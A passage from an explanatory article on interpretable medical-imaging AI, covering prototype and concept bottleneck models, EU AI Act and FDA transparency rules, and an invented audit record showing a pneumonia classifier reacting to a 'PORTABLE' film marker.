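Some researchers would rather replace after-the-fact maps with models that people can interpret directly. A prototype model compares parts of a new image with stored examples and bases its decision on the similarities. It can show a radiologist the stored example that a suspicious area resembles. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named features, such as cloudiness in the lungs, and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone.

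Suppose a concept bottleneck model reports pneumonia when this score is above zero:

$$f=2\times\text{cloudiness}+0.5\times\text{fluid}-1$$

When cloudiness is 0.9 and fluid is 0.2, the score is 0.9. A radiologist who sees no cloudiness can set that value to 0, and the score falls to −0.9. A saliency map does not allow this kind of correction. The calculation also shows exactly how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis.

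The estimates still come from a neural network, which might rate a film as cloudy because of a hospital marker. Training usually requires labels for the features as well as the disease. With prototype models, a person may think a prototype looks similar to the image for reasons that have little to do with the model's comparison. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) also found in *Birds look like cars* that an attacker can manipulate the explanations of these models.

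Developers long assumed that interpretable models were less accurate, but researchers increasingly dispute this. The radiology review finds a strong argument for preferring an interpretable model when its performance is comparable. A buyer should still put it through the same edit tests and external tests as any other classifier.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires saliency maps or any test of them.

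The AI Act classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 13, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The company providing the system must also supply clear instructions. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, presents explanation techniques as one way to help meet these duties, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

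Article 14 of the Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance on it and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but the right does not extend to medical devices, so it will not cover an X-ray classifier even after all of the Act's provisions take effect.

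Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the supporting technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared, the one on quality management. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law.

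The arrangement may change again before 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for these products. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that a parliamentary committee has largely kept the proposal.

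In the United States, the FDA regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device, whether or not the software explains its output. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency, which encourage companies to tell users about a product's intended use, performance, limitations and data and, where appropriate, how the model works. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, also non-binding, recommends reporting performance in relevant patient groups as well.

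A hospital that wants edited-image tests or results for each scanner therefore has to request them in its purchasing contract or run the tests itself.

### A record of one audit

Sarpong and Commey's checklist of July 2026 is a good starting point for the written record. The auditor reports the settings, the method's mathematical guarantees, a randomisation check, a measure of faithfulness or stability (preferably both), and the method's known weaknesses in that context. The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It was designed for research on attribution, so an audit also needs entries on access, tampering, independent tests and the conclusion.

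The record below is for an invented pneumonia classifier, and all its figures are invented too.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | Does version 3.2 use markings outside the lungs when it reports pneumonia on this hospital's adult chest X-rays? |
| Access | Weights and image-processing code, but no training data. The company says that it did not train on this hospital's films. The auditor could not check this. |
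| Films | 1,200 consecutive films, 200 of them with pneumonia according to two radiologists. A fixed machine took 800 (80 with pneumonia). A portable machine, which prints PORTABLE on every film, took 400 (120 with pneumonia). |
| Map settings, fixed in advance | Raw pneumonia score; 200 random films, with the seed on file. Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline and 200 steps. Occlusion with patches of 16, 32 and 64 pixels, filled to match the surroundings. Signs kept; one colour scale for each method. |
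| Guarantees and weaknesses | Integrated Gradients values add up to the score difference, with an error below 1%. A blurred baseline gives little weight to smooth haze. Occlusion can miss a cue that has a substitute elsewhere. |
| Map checks | With random weights, signed Integrated Gradients maps had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the originals. Covering the top tenth of the map lowered the score more than covering a random tenth on 171 of 200 films. |
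| Map result | Both methods highlighted the word PORTABLE on 52 of the 66 portable films in the sample. |
| Edit test | Removing the word changed 44 of 400 decisions; control edits changed 6. Inserting it into the other films changed 72 of 800 decisions; control edits changed 9. |
| Results by group | AUC of 0.85 overall (95% interval 0.82 to 0.88), 0.82 on the fixed machine and 0.79 on the portable one. The company advertises 0.93. No clear difference between men and women. Only 14 pneumonia patients were under 40, too few to judge. |
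| Possible tampering | Staff took signed films from the archive. The installed weights matched the audited copy, and the auditor's maps matched the company's display. The company could have altered the model before the audit. |
| Conclusion | Version 3.2 responds to the word PORTABLE. Removing it changes 11% of decisions on this hospital's portable films. The audit did not establish what the other decisions rely on, or whether the model has other shortcuts. |

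The conclusion is based on the edit test rather than the maps. The AUCs support that conclusion, because the model ranks patients better across the two machines than within either one. They don't prove that the word is the whole reason, since portable films differ from the others in many ways. The drop from the advertised 0.93 to 0.85 could have several causes, including a different mix of patients.

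If the edits had made no difference, the auditor could have reported only that the word had no detectable effect on these films. To claim that the model relies on signs of pneumonia in the lungs, the auditor would need a separate test, such as adding realistic signs of the disease to healthy films. The company might respond to the actual result by masking the word before classification. The hospital should then repeat the comparison between machines, because the model may still recognise a portable film by its contrast or the patient's position.
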